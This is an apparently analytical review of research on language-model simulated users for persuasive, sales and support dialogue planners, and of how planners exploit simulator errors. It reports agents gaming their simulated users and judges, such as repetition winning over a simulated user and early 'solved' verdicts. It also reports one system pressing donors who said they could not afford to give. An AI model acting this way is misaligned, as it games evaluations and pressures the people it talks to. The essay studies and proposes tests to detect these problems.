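The top row compares one group of participants with another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall. The simulators were generally too cooperative. They gave all the details at the start and stayed polite. When the agent made a mistake, they tried a different approach, whereas people were more likely to complain. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with some simulators.

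Style was a poor guide to results. Qwen3-235B wrote most like a person and GPT-4o was far worse, yet GPT-4o came at least as close to people on how often the agent succeeded. (The differences in ECE are about as large as the variation between groups of participants, so they don't establish that GPT-4o was better.)

The study also can't measure the kind of decision that matters in persuasion, because each participant received a goal. Someone told to book a flight to Seattle won't decide to stay home. Chen criticizes the whole line of research for this reason, arguing that participants who role-play an assigned goal have no real willingness that they could lose.

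In one test, rewriting the prompt did not work well as a fix for stiff, cooperative simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in the agent's success grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

Detailed information about the individual user seems to help more. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated the assistants. GPT-4o then simulated those people, and a model rated how well the assistants did with the simulated users. Adding a profile of each user raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing.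 A rank correlation of 1 means that both sets of ratings put the assistants in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

In tutoring, the most useful profile described how the student interacted, for example whether they asked for clarification or gave feedback. A description of writing style alone made little difference. The interaction profile also cut the average message from 90 words to 24, closer to the 16 that people wrote.

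These correlations cover 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant's sessions on the hardest problems, so they don't show that the simulator can predict an individual session. Dou and colleagues also took each profile from the transcript of the conversation they were about to simulate. A planner talking to a new user has no such transcript, although it could start to build a profile from the first few messages.

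Researchers in persuasive dialogue have often checked only whether their simulators sound human. For a persuasion and emotional support system, *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) reports that three annotators labelled conversations "human" 48% of the time and "simulator" 32% of the time, and couldn't tell in the remaining 20%. A simulated donor could pass this test and still give money far more easily than a real person would.

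### Training a model to be the user

Most simulated users are chat assistants prompted to act as someone else. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a bad starting point, because developers have trained these models to be helpful, thorough and agreeable. They instead trained models on 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to write the person's messages. Each model receives a one-line summary of what the user wants and can output a special token to end the conversation.

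Their larger model, UserLM-8b, was better at ending conversations at the right time. On a 100-point scale that penalises stopping too early or going on too long, it scored 64, while no prompted assistant scored above 16 and GPT-4o scored 1. When the other side couldn't answer a question and suggested a different topic, UserLM-8b kept to its original question 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. A simulated donor or buyer that drops its goal as easily as GPT-4o did will make any persuader look effective.

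Models that were better assistants weren't reliably better at simulating users. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini on only three of the six tests, and it was much worse at staying in the user's role.

GPT-4o solved 57.4% of maths and coding problems when UserLM-8b played the user, and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues present the lower figure as the more realistic estimate, but no people attempted the same problems in that experiment. An assistant can also do worse with a simulator because the simulator plays its role badly. In the customer service study, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the agent's low success rate with UserLM-8b to the simulator's trouble following complex instructions.

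UserLM-8b learned to predict the next message, while *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator to match the course and outcome of a whole conversation. The data came from a mobile app on which people chat with businesses such as clinics and car dealers. A conversation counts as a conversion if the user leaves contact details.

The training has two stages. The model first imitates real users' messages, and also learns to give an intent score at each turn for how close the user is to converting. It then holds complete conversations with a fixed assistant and receives a reward for ending with the same intent as the real user and for getting there in a similar way. The second part of the reward is

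$$R_{\text{traj}} = \eta\,\exp\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|T^* - T|}{T}\right]$$

$T$ and $T^*$ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and $D$ is the total difference between their intent scores after aligning them to allow for different speeds. If the real user's scores were 1, 2, 2, 4 and the simulated user's were 1, 2, 4, the alignment matches the simulated user's single 2 with both of the real user's 2s. $D$ is then 0, and the simulator loses reward only for finishing a turn early. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the penalties, and $\eta$ lowers the reward if the scores barely change during the conversation.

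Annotators saw pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to pick the real user. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model simulated the user, but 49.5% of the time when TRACER did, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers also compared outcomes. A general-purpose model that tossed a coin would have done about as well as most of these at predicting which users converted:

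| Simulator | Share who convert | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 51% | – |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 56% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 80% | 58% |
| TRACER, imitation only | 12% | 58% |
| TRACER, fully trained | 51% | 79% |

Simulated users can write like real people without making the same decisions. The clearest example is the version of TRACER that had only learned to imitate messages. It sounded nearly human, with annotators picking out the real user only 62% of the time, but 12% of its simulated users converted, compared with 51% of real users.

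A planner needs accurate predictions of how each move changes the user's intent, as well as the right overall conversion rate. Three annotators judged the change in intent at 449 moments, and TRACER matched their judgments on 89% of the falls, 81% of the rises and 74% of the cases with no change. These judgments are the annotators' expectations, though, not users' own reactions. TRACER also ranked seven assistants in nearly the same order as people who role-played the customers. Both results are encouraging, but leaving a phone number is a much smaller commitment than making a purchase or a donation, and most of the tests used the same app that supplied the training data.

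### Customers who don't buy

Unlike most of this research, Chen's study involves real people who decided whether to spend their own money. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. In 793 of them, the customer paid, and Chen cut those conversations off at the moment of payment so that later messages couldn't reveal the outcome.

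A simulated customer who chats freely soon ends up in a different conversation from the real one, which makes the simulated and real replies hard to compare. Chen avoided this by stopping real conversations about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through and having Claude write the parent's next message. Claude received the conversation up to that point and a profile with details such as the child's age and job. The test used 374 conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers.

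A language model then assigned both the real and the simulated reply to one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias is the simulated stage minus the real one:

$$D(h) = \delta(\text{simulated reply}) - \delta(\text{real reply})$$

In one case the real parent wrote "Busy", which is resisting, and the simulated parent asked "How much?", which is considering. The bias there is +3. Chen averages the bias within each conversation and then compares non-buyers with buyers:

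| Simulator | Bias for non-buyers | Bias for buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

On average, Claude's simulated replies were about as keen as the real ones for people who went on to buy, but much too keen for people who didn't. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real replies were resisting, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while the share at the considering stage rose from 21.9% to 40.1%. The share at the deciding stage was 4.3% in both, so the simulator made non-buyers seem more interested than they were without making them seem readier to buy.

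Simulated buyers matched real ones almost exactly, as Chen says, but only on average. The considering stage was too common among simulated buyers as well, at 46.6% compared with 33.7% for real ones, so errors in other stages must have offset this.

The size of the error also depended on what the sales agent had just done, which is the kind of error that can mislead a planner. These are the shares of replies at the considering stage after five kinds of move:

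| Agent's last move | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 4% | 5% |
| Reassurance | 13% | 15% |
| Answer to an objection | 27% | 44% |
| Push to close the sale | 41% | 52% |
| Sales pitch | 45% | 75% |

Chen concludes that an agent that learned from these simulated customers would pitch and push too much. The table only partly supports this, because the five moves rank in the same order in both columns. A planner whose only goal was to get customers to consider the offer would choose a pitch whichever column it used. The danger is greater when the planner has to weigh a pitch now against groundwork that helps later, because the simulator exaggerates the benefit of a pitch by 30 points and that of a question by one. The agent also chose when to make each move, so part of the difference between rows may come from when it tends to pitch.

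### Can a prompt make simulated customers leave?

When Chen told Claude that the parent might be uninterested, impatient or unwilling to reply, the average bias fell from +0.24 to −0.04. But the difference between non-buyers and buyers only fell from 0.30 to 0.29, because the simulated buyers were now too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction just moved the error from one group to the other, and that prompting can't fix it.

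This conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some difference on this measure. Suppose that at a given point in the conversation, half of the customers will buy and reply at stage 3, while the other half won't buy and reply at stage 0. A simulator given only the conversation can't distinguish the two groups, so at best it replies at stage 3 half the time and at stage 0 half the time, averaging 1.5. Its bias is then +1.5 for non-buyers and −1.5 for buyers, a difference of 3, even though its proportions are exactly right.

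The simulator with the extra instruction shows this pattern to a lesser degree. It is slightly too keen when playing non-buyers and slightly too reluctant when playing buyers. Weighted by the share of the service's customers who bought, its average bias is about +0.02, compared with +0.31 without the instruction. A planner doesn't know who will buy either, so it needs a simulator that produces the right mix of reactions at each point in the conversation. By that standard, the instruction may have helped a good deal. It is unknown whether the instruction also corrected the exaggerated response to a sales pitch, because the comparison of moves used the simulator without it.

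The study has other limits, as expected of a first attempt. It has one author and covers one service, in a culture where parents may prefer to refuse indirectly. A language model assigned all the stage labels, and no person checked them, though a judge model from a different company gave similar results. The method also assesses one reply at a time, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over the simulated conversations that a tree search relies on.

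Simulated customers can be too reluctant or too willing, depending on the model. In the TRACER comparison, 51% of the real users converted, but simulations of those same users converted 6% of the time with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 80% with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. A designer can't correct for a simulator's bias without measuring it for that model and task.

### Which arguments change a mind?

A planner like GDP-Zero chooses among appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, so its simulated user has to respond to each about as strongly as people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changed their view. The researchers matched 3,016 of these replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then told eight language models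 to act as the poster and judge each reply.

The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Some models accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than the posters did, and more to signs of credibility. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more open to replies that brought in new material.

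The posters' private reasons aren't in the text, so no outside reader could agree with them perfectly on this test, but that doesn't explain why the models consistently preferred credibility over emotion. If the same preference holds in fundraising, a search with a simulated donor will choose too few emotional appeals, however many simulations it runs. Checking with a second model may not reveal the mistake, because the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

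Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied whether users object more when an assistant disagrees with them. In 1,777 real conversations with ChatGPT, users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges to their position and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

When GPT-6 Luna simulated the user, its replies depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed the user's position, the simulator disputed the endorsement 16% of the time if the position was correct and 58% of the time if it was wrong. Real users did so 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulated user attacked it, even though it was supposed to be the user's own view.

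Other models did better on this test. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43% of challenges and 24% of endorsements. It objected far too often, but it reacted to disagreement about as much as people do. This kind of error is less harmful for a planner, like that of the simulated donor who is 20 points too generous after every act.

Huang's result for GPT-6 Luna depends on which replies count as pushback. After a challenge, the simulator often claimed that the assistant had misunderstood ("I meant ..."). If all such replies count, the difference from real users disappears. Huang estimates that about half should count, which leaves a smaller difference. Language models did all the labelling, and one of the alternative judges found almost no difference.

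### A simulator that knows both sides

A simulated user knows things the real person doesn't, and GPT-6 Luna's habit of correcting its own character is one form of this problem. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how much such knowledge can change a conversation. They compared dialogues that one model scripted in full, knowing both characters' goals and secrets, with dialogues between two agents that each knew only their own.

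In a bargaining task based on Craigslist, the scripted characters reached a deal 94% of the time and the separate agents 30%. In another task, two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The friend's name came up on average 13% of the way into the scripted conversations and 39% of the way into those between separate agents. The scripted characters seemed to guess the name almost at once because the model writing their lines had read both lists.

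A third version kept the agents separate but let each see the other's information. In the party task, this worked about as well as a script. In bargaining it did significantly worse, so shared knowledge can't explain all the deals reached in scripts. A single model writing both sides also tends to steer the conversation towards agreement. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on scripted conversations, its separate agents reached a deal 93% of the time, apparently because they had learned to agree.

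The models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, are old. Without a deal rate for people, it isn't clear how far 94% is from reality, and the separate agents may have been too stubborn. But the same kind of mistake still appears in newer work. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan et al., 2026) gives an example in which one character mentions only "a personal situation" and the other, in a script by a single model, replies "Family comes first".

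GDP-Zero's search falls between having one model write a whole script and having two separate agents talk to each other. ChatGPT writes both speakers' lines, but from different prompts, so it isn't writing toward an agreed ending. However, the simulated donor has no private facts, such as a tight budget or a bad experience with another charity, and it has as much information about Save the Children as the persuader does. A real person may never have heard of the charity. The problem is worse in tutoring, because the simulated student is a model that can already speak Italian.

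Telling the model to ignore what it knows is unlikely to be enough. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models received a secret word and wrote a story without mentioning it. The word never appeared, but it influenced their other choices. Given two stories, a second model could often tell which one the secret had influenced, with 83% to 84% accuracy for stories by some models of 12 billion parameters or more. It could not tell when the stories were by smaller models.

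Huang gave GPT-6 Luna a similar instruction: to use only what the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The model then attacked its own mistaken position in 41% of cases, down from 57%. But it disputed 52% of the challenges that were wrong, barely down from 54%, so it was still checking facts.

Training seems to work better than instructions for making simulated users match real people. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), one speaker used a rare word from the other's biography in 28.6% of dialogues by a model without special training, and in 2.2% after training on conversations between strangers.

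Simulated users can also reveal less than real people do. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a hand-built target that revealed its preferences only when asked directly. Real people were easier to persuade, partly because they volunteered what they cared about.

### Giving the simulated user explicit beliefs

The simulators so far represent a user's opinion only as text generated by a language model. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) represents it as numbers. For a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid", it builds a Bayesian network, which links the probability of the claim to the probabilities of a few related beliefs, such as that short videos reduce attention span. A change in one belief then changes the others.

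Each turn has three steps. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate points and notes which belief each one targets, in which direction, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority. A fixed rule then raises or lowers the probabilities, giving more weight to the kind of argument that most easily sways this simulated person. Finally, the language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

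To see how people's beliefs change, the researchers had GPT-5 argue with participants, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. About half hardly changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then gradually went part of the way back.

A language model rated the simulator's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for a plain language model. The judge saw the belief ratings as well as the messages, so the test covers more than style. However, it still measures whether the behaviour looks plausible, not whether it is correct.

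The direct test of prediction gave a much weaker result. For one claim, 76 people reported their related beliefs before and after the conversation. The researchers gave each simulator the starting beliefs of a real participant, then compared its results with those of other people who had started from similar beliefs. The error, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages the differences in the final belief about the claim, the final related beliefs, and how much those related beliefs changed.

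| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Belief-tracing simulator | 0.143 |
| Language model with the network in its prompt | 0.145 |
| Plain language model | 0.145 |
| Another person with similar beliefs | 0.151 |

The belief-tracing simulator's error was less than 2% lower than the plain model's, which Moore and colleagues call a pilot signal. All three simulators also had a lower error than another real person, but this is probably due more to the measure than to the simulators. People vary widely, so a cautious prediction near the middle will usually be closer to a given person than a second person picked at random.

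The simulators differed much more in how they responded to bad arguments. The researchers tested a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" every turn. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the plain model's belief hardly moved from 0.03 when GPT-5 argued with it, but rose to 0.92 when the persuader just repeated itself. Across 27 claims, the repeating persuader ranked second of six against the plain model, ahead of four leading language models. It ranked first against the model with the network in its prompt and last against the belief-tracing simulator.

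The researchers used only simulated people in this comparison, so they had to assume that repetition wouldn't persuade real ones. If that assumption is right, a planner that searched with the plain model as its simulated user could select saying the same sentence four times as its best strategy.

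## What goes wrong when a planner exploits its simulated user, and can it be fixed?

A planner exploits its simulated user when its success depends on the simulator's errors, so that the same moves would work less well on people. For example, a simulated user might give in whenever someone repeats a sentence. A search can find that weakness without anyone intending it to, because it picks the move with the highest estimated value. The estimate can be high because the move is good or because the simulator is wrong about it, and nothing in the search distinguishes the two.

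### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose that seven dialogue acts are all worth exactly 0.30, and that the search estimates each one with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.2. Each estimate is right on average. But the search picks the act with the highest estimate, and the largest of seven such errors averages

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big] \approx 1.35 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

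The winning act therefore looks as if it were worth about 0.57. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Looking further ahead makes it worse, because there are more candidates. Seven acts over two turns make 49 sequences, and if their errors were independent, the best-looking sequence would be overrated by about 0.45. (Sequences that begin with the same act share some of their error, so the real figure would be lower.)

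When all the acts are equally good, this makes only the planner's forecast wrong. When they differ, it can also lead the planner to choose a worse act. Suppose a question is worth 0.40 and a donation request 0.30. The table shows how often the planner would wrongly choose the request, first with random errors alone and then with a simulator that also overrates requests by 0.15.

| Simulations per act | Random error | Wrong choice, no bias | Wrong choice, biased simulator |
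|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 0.20 | 36% | 57% |
| 4 times as many | 0.10 | 24% | 64% |
| 16 times as many | 0.05 | 8% | 76% |
| 100 times as many | 0.02 | Under 0.1% | 96% |

Random error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations, so more search fixes the planner's mistakes when its estimates are unbiased. But if bias makes a worse act score higher, more search makes the planner choose that act more consistently, because random error less often leads it to the better one.

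Tree search already limits the random part. It retries acts that have scored well, and a lucky average tends to fall with more tries. A designer can also choose the act with one set of simulations and estimate its value with a fresh set, which removes the 0.27. Neither method helps with a simulator that is too agreeable, because the new simulations are too agreeable as well. The bias can also differ from act to act, as it does in the right-hand column. Chen's simulated customers, for example, overreacted to sales pitches far more than to neutral questions.

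### Rehearsing with the examiner

Testing a planner with a different simulated user could expose these errors. But the planners with the most impressive scores seem to have been tested with the same simulated user they used during search.

In DPDP, He and colleagues use one version of ChatGPT to write the system's lines, play the user and judge the result. They give a single user prompt for each task, and the search scores its simulated conversations by the same method that the test uses to decide whether the real conversation has succeeded. NRPA-GD has the same arrangement. Wang and colleagues reuse DPDP's prompts for these tasks, build on GDP-Zero's code, and use the same model for the system and the user.

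The planner can therefore try out a line on the same model that will play the user in the test. Because the model samples its replies afresh, the user in the test may answer differently than it did during planning. But any settled habit of the model, such as thanking a therapist for almost any suggestion, will appear in both.

Sharing a model would be even worse if the search could see the other side's secrets, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. That can't leak in either paper because the prompts give the seller no minimum price. The seller has only a target price, which is the listed price, and it states this in its opening line. The buyer's target appears only in the buyer's prompt.

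So the search has no information about the seller that a real buyer wouldn't have. But the prompt also doesn't stop the seller from accepting a terrible offer. How far the seller lowers its price depends on the language model's tendencies, and a planner that simulates the negotiation dozens of times can find what makes it concede. NRPA-GD's good prices may partly reflect how easily ChatGPT concedes when it has no minimum price.

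### Solved in two turns

Better planning and exploiting the simulated user both raise the success rate, so the transcripts are more informative than the scores. He et al. print several conversations with the same simulated patient, who fears losing a job. The conversation with PPDPP ended after three turns, when the patient was "ready to work on finding ways to cope". The one with DPDP's policy model ended after five, just after the patient asked to talk about resilience and other careers. Both ended before the eight-turn limit, which means the judge had counted the problem as solved, although the patient had only agreed to start working on it.

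Such verdicts help explain DPDP's two-turn average with full search, which He and colleagues call "clearly unrealistic". They add that the judge's mistakes distorted the rewards during training, where human assessment was too expensive to correct them. A policy that learns from such rewards will favour remarks that bring an early verdict of "solved", and a search guided by the same judge will look for more of them.

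NRPA-GD's 100% success rate in emotional support, tutoring and negotiation is suspicious for a similar reason. Some real patients don't improve, some students don't learn and some sellers don't sell, whatever the other side does. If a simulator never produces such cases, researchers can't use it to find where a planner fails.

### More kinds of user

One remedy is to train the planner on more than one simulated user. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) first measured how much a planner's success varies between users. They created 300 simulated users for each task, covering 20 combinations of a personality trait and a decision-making style, and gave them tactics for resisting persuasion. PPDPP, which had trained on a single simulated user, persuaded 53% of the donors with a "behavioural" decision style, 37 percentage points more than the plain model, but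 12% of those with a "directive" style, two points fewer than the plain model.

TRIP, a planner by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, trains with 40 simulated users who have different personas. At each turn, a language model predicts what the user wants and what they are likely to say next. A small trained network uses these predictions and the conversation to pick the strategy. TRIP did better than the other planners across all the personas. The researchers also had people evaluate the finished agents.

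The 300 test users come from the same 20 combinations as the 40 practice users, so the test covers new individuals but no new types of user. A persona also changes only the model's instructions. If the underlying model responds too favorably to sales pitches under every persona, using 40 of them won't correct the error.

Instructions to resist can also backfire. Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, began by telling simulated donors to resist but gave this up because the replies became "biased and repetitive". They varied the donors' initial willingness instead. GPT-4o played both sides, and a conversation counted as a success only if the donor clearly intended to give within ten turns:

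| Donor's initial attitude | Plain GPT-4o | GPT-4o with 31 described strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Very keen | 96% | 100% |
| Keen | 95% | 95% |
| Undecided | 45% | 89% |
| Reluctant | 25% | 81% |
| Firmly against | 8% | 50% |

Varying the simulated donors' initial willingness to give makes the test much more informative, because an average over all donors would hide that the keen ones need no persuading. In the bottom row, half of the donors who began by explicitly refusing changed their minds in a short chat. This result is harder to believe, and the simulator may still be too easy to persuade when it plays the most resistant donors. Two annotators compared and rated transcripts in this study, but nobody tested the chatbot on real donors.

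### A model of the individual

Another approach is to infer what the user is like during the conversation. UDP (Wang et al., 2025) builds a profile of the user with a diffusion model, a generative model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step. It then predicts the user's reactions and concentrates its training on the hardest cases.

Knowing an individual's concerns can clearly help an agent persuade them. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied sales calls for the Chinese delivery company Meituan, with simulated merchants and couriers as customers. Each customer had three to six hidden concerns, such as money. Neither giving the sales agent 16 attempts at each call nor training it with ordinary reinforcement learning raised the acceptance rate much. Telling the agent the hidden concerns raised it substantially.

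But that simulator's rules let a customer accept only after the agent has resolved enough of the concerns, so an agent that knows the concerns already knows part of how it will be scored. Real customers may accept for other reasons, or refuse even after hearing a good answer to every concern.

A portrait is a prediction, so the search can exploit its errors too. If the planner wrongly infers that a donor responds to emotional stories, it will rate them highly for that donor, and more simulations with the same portrait will confirm the mistake. Unlike a fixed persona, though, the portrait can be corrected using the donor's next real reply.

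### Learning without a simulated user

LDPP (2025) removes the simulated user from training. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a small set of hidden variables, to find recurring strategies in real conversations. It then trains a planner to choose among these strategies, using only the recorded conversations.

A planner that uses recorded conversations instead of a simulator has no simulator to exploit, but the recordings show only the results of what people actually said. PersuasionForGood has 1,017 dialogues, and if persuaders rarely asked for money at the second turn, a few lucky donations could make that look like an excellent move. The planner would then face the optimiser's curse again, with the largest errors on the rarest moves. The recordings also contain no evidence about strategies that no persuader tried.

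*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates on PersuasionForGood from earlier work: 49.5% for TRIP, 59.8% for UDP and 79.5% for LDPP. We can't use these figures to rank the remedies, because the planners ran on different language models and the tests differed. For example, the list gives GDP-Zero an average of 9.12 turns, which would be impossible under the eight-turn limit that Liu and colleagues use for their own system.

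GDP-Zero's success rate in that list is 32.8%, below the 46.8% of a plain model. This would be expected if the search planned with a simulated donor who was easy to persuade and was then tested on a more difficult one, although the list doesn't establish the cause.

### Training the user to resist

Adversarial training also trains the simulated user, so a trick that works on it now may fail later. GAIA (2025), as Liu and colleagues describe it, treats the conversation as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This roughly fits haggling over a price, but it fits asking for charitable donations less well, because a donor whose only aim is to defeat the persuader should refuse every request, however good the reasons.

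Liu and colleagues try to avoid that outcome with their own method, MASP. A frozen model estimates the simulated user's state of mind: a belief, a desire and an intention in words, plus numbers for receptivity, confidence and mood. Progress $s_t$ measures how far this state has moved from the user's own starting point (0) towards a target (1). For a donor, the target is to trust the charity and intend to give now. The system earns a reward for progress and loses some for misjudging the user's state. The user's reward is

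$$r_t^U = -w_{\text{prog}}\,\Delta s_t + w_{\text{rat}}\,q_t$$

Here $\Delta s_t$ is the progress in that turn, and $q_t$ is the verdict of a language model on whether the reply was rational: 1 for yes, −1 for no, and 0 if the verdict is unreadable. On PersuasionForGood, $w_{\text{prog}}$ is 1 and $w_{\text{rat}}$ is 0.5, which gives rewards like these:

| Simulated user's reply | $\Delta s_t$ | $q_t$ | Reward | Reward if $w_{\text{rat}} = 0$ |
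|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds firm when there is no good reason to change | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Warms to the idea after a good reason | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Holds firm despite a good reason | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gives way for no reason | 0.3 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

With the rationality term, a donor who hears a good reason scores higher by becoming more willing to donate than by refusing. Without it, refusing always scores higher. Liu and colleagues set $w_{\text{rat}}$ to 0, as in the last column, on all their other tasks, including emotional support and price negotiation, so the rational opponent in the paper's argument exists on only one task out of four. On those other tasks, only a penalty for straying too far from the original imitation of human users limits how much the simulated user resists.

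The next table compares MASP with two simpler versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model. One only imitates human persuaders, and the other adds a hand-written scaffold but no adversarial training. Each cell gives the success rate with "soft" users, then with "hard" ones.

| Task | Imitation only | With scaffold | MASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuasionForGood | 0.616, 0.576 | 0.677, 0.616 | 0.859, 0.788 |
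| ESConv | 0.467, 0.390 | 0.969, 0.980 | 0.990, 1.000 |
| CraigslistBargain | 0.646, 0.558 | 0.431, 0.315 | 0.689, 0.621 |

MASP has the best score in every row. On PersuasionForGood, though, the hard donors weren't much harder. Against them, MASP succeeded in seven fewer of 99 conversations, and the other two versions in four and six fewer. The personas in the TRIP study produced far larger differences. Only MASP had trained against the hard donors, so it was again tested on a simulator it had practised with. A third simulator was tougher than either, and MASP still led, with about 74%.

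On ESConv, MASP succeeded with every hard user, and slightly faster than with the soft ones. This is largely because a patient who felt "somewhat better" counted as a success. In a run with a smaller model and hard users, 194 of the 195 successes were of this kind, and only one patient's problem was resolved. On EmpatheticDialogues, another set of emotional conversations, Liu and colleagues counted only full resolution as success, and MASP's success rate was 9% with soft users and 7% with hard ones.

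Adversarial training was meant to make the seller harder to bargain with, but in price negotiation the trained seller accepted buyer-friendly deals more often than the untrained one. Liu and colleagues therefore swapped the labels and called the untrained seller "hard". One possible reason for the reversal is that the reward measures resistance by the seller's estimated state of mind and not by the price, so a seller could earn it by sounding unconvinced while still accepting a low price.

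### What adversarial training added

MASP's gains on PersuasionForGood don't come from the adversary alone. The scaffold consists of an opening routine and a rule that inserts a request for a donation. Removing parts of the system gives these success rates, again with soft and then hard donors:

| | No scaffold | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.616, 0.576 | 0.677, 0.616 |
| Adversarial training | 0.606, 0.626 | 0.859, 0.788 |

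Without the scaffold, adversarial training made almost no difference with soft donors and added five points with hard ones, a gain that could be chance in 99 conversations. With the scaffold, it added 17 or 18 points. The training seems to have taught the model to use the scaffold well rather than to persuade without it.

Liu and colleagues found one shortcut themselves. When they removed only the opening routine, MASP learned to ask early, and the simulated donors often agreed before hearing any reason to. It became slightly faster with soft donors, and its ordinary success rate barely changed, at 83%. But its success rate fell from 56% to 28% on a stricter measure, which counts a success only if the donor's behaviour was rational up to that point.

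Even for the full system, only 55 of the 85 successes with soft donors passed the stricter test. This second measure is probably the most useful part of the study. Human annotators agreed with the rationality judge on 92% of the turns they labelled, so it is a reasonable check, although it assesses whether a reply makes sense, not whether a real donor would have given it.

MASP still used some pressure tactics. In 10 of its 21 failures with hard donors, it kept pressing the donor, sometimes after the donor had explained that they couldn't afford to give. Simulated users rarely walk away, so the planner loses little more than a few turns by pressing on. Liu and colleagues suggest that the system should sometimes end the conversation politely, and acknowledge that their results don't establish how MASP would perform with real users.

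### A test that would detect exploitation

A researcher could detect exploitation by running the same planner with three kinds of user: the simulator it searches with, a held-out simulator that played no part in its search or training, and people. The held-out simulator should come from another model family, and so should the judge.

Some simulators are stricter than others, so the comparison should be between gains rather than scores. Suppose search raises the success rate from 60% to 90% with the planner's own simulated user, but from 50% to 55% with the held-out one. The evidence of exploitation is that the gain shrinks from 30 points to 5. Repeating the comparison with 10, 50 and 200 simulations per turn would strengthen that evidence, since a planner that exploits errors should keep improving with its own user while its results with the held-out user level off or fall.

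Zhang, Gao and colleagues ran much of the simulated part of this test, but with a trained sales agent rather than a search. They trained the agent with Qwen3.5 as the customer, then tested it on new customers played by six models. These models differed greatly in strictness even with identical personas, and the untrained agents almost never succeeded when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. Training raised the acceptance rate with all six models, by about 14 or 15 points on average, which is good evidence that the agent hadn't just learned the quirks of Qwen3.5.

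It could still have learned the quirks of the simulator's design, because all six models followed the same rules about which concerns a customer can have and when an answer resolves them. A stronger test would change the rules and the prompt along with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the large models playing the sales agent, perhaps partly because it also played the customer in the main test.

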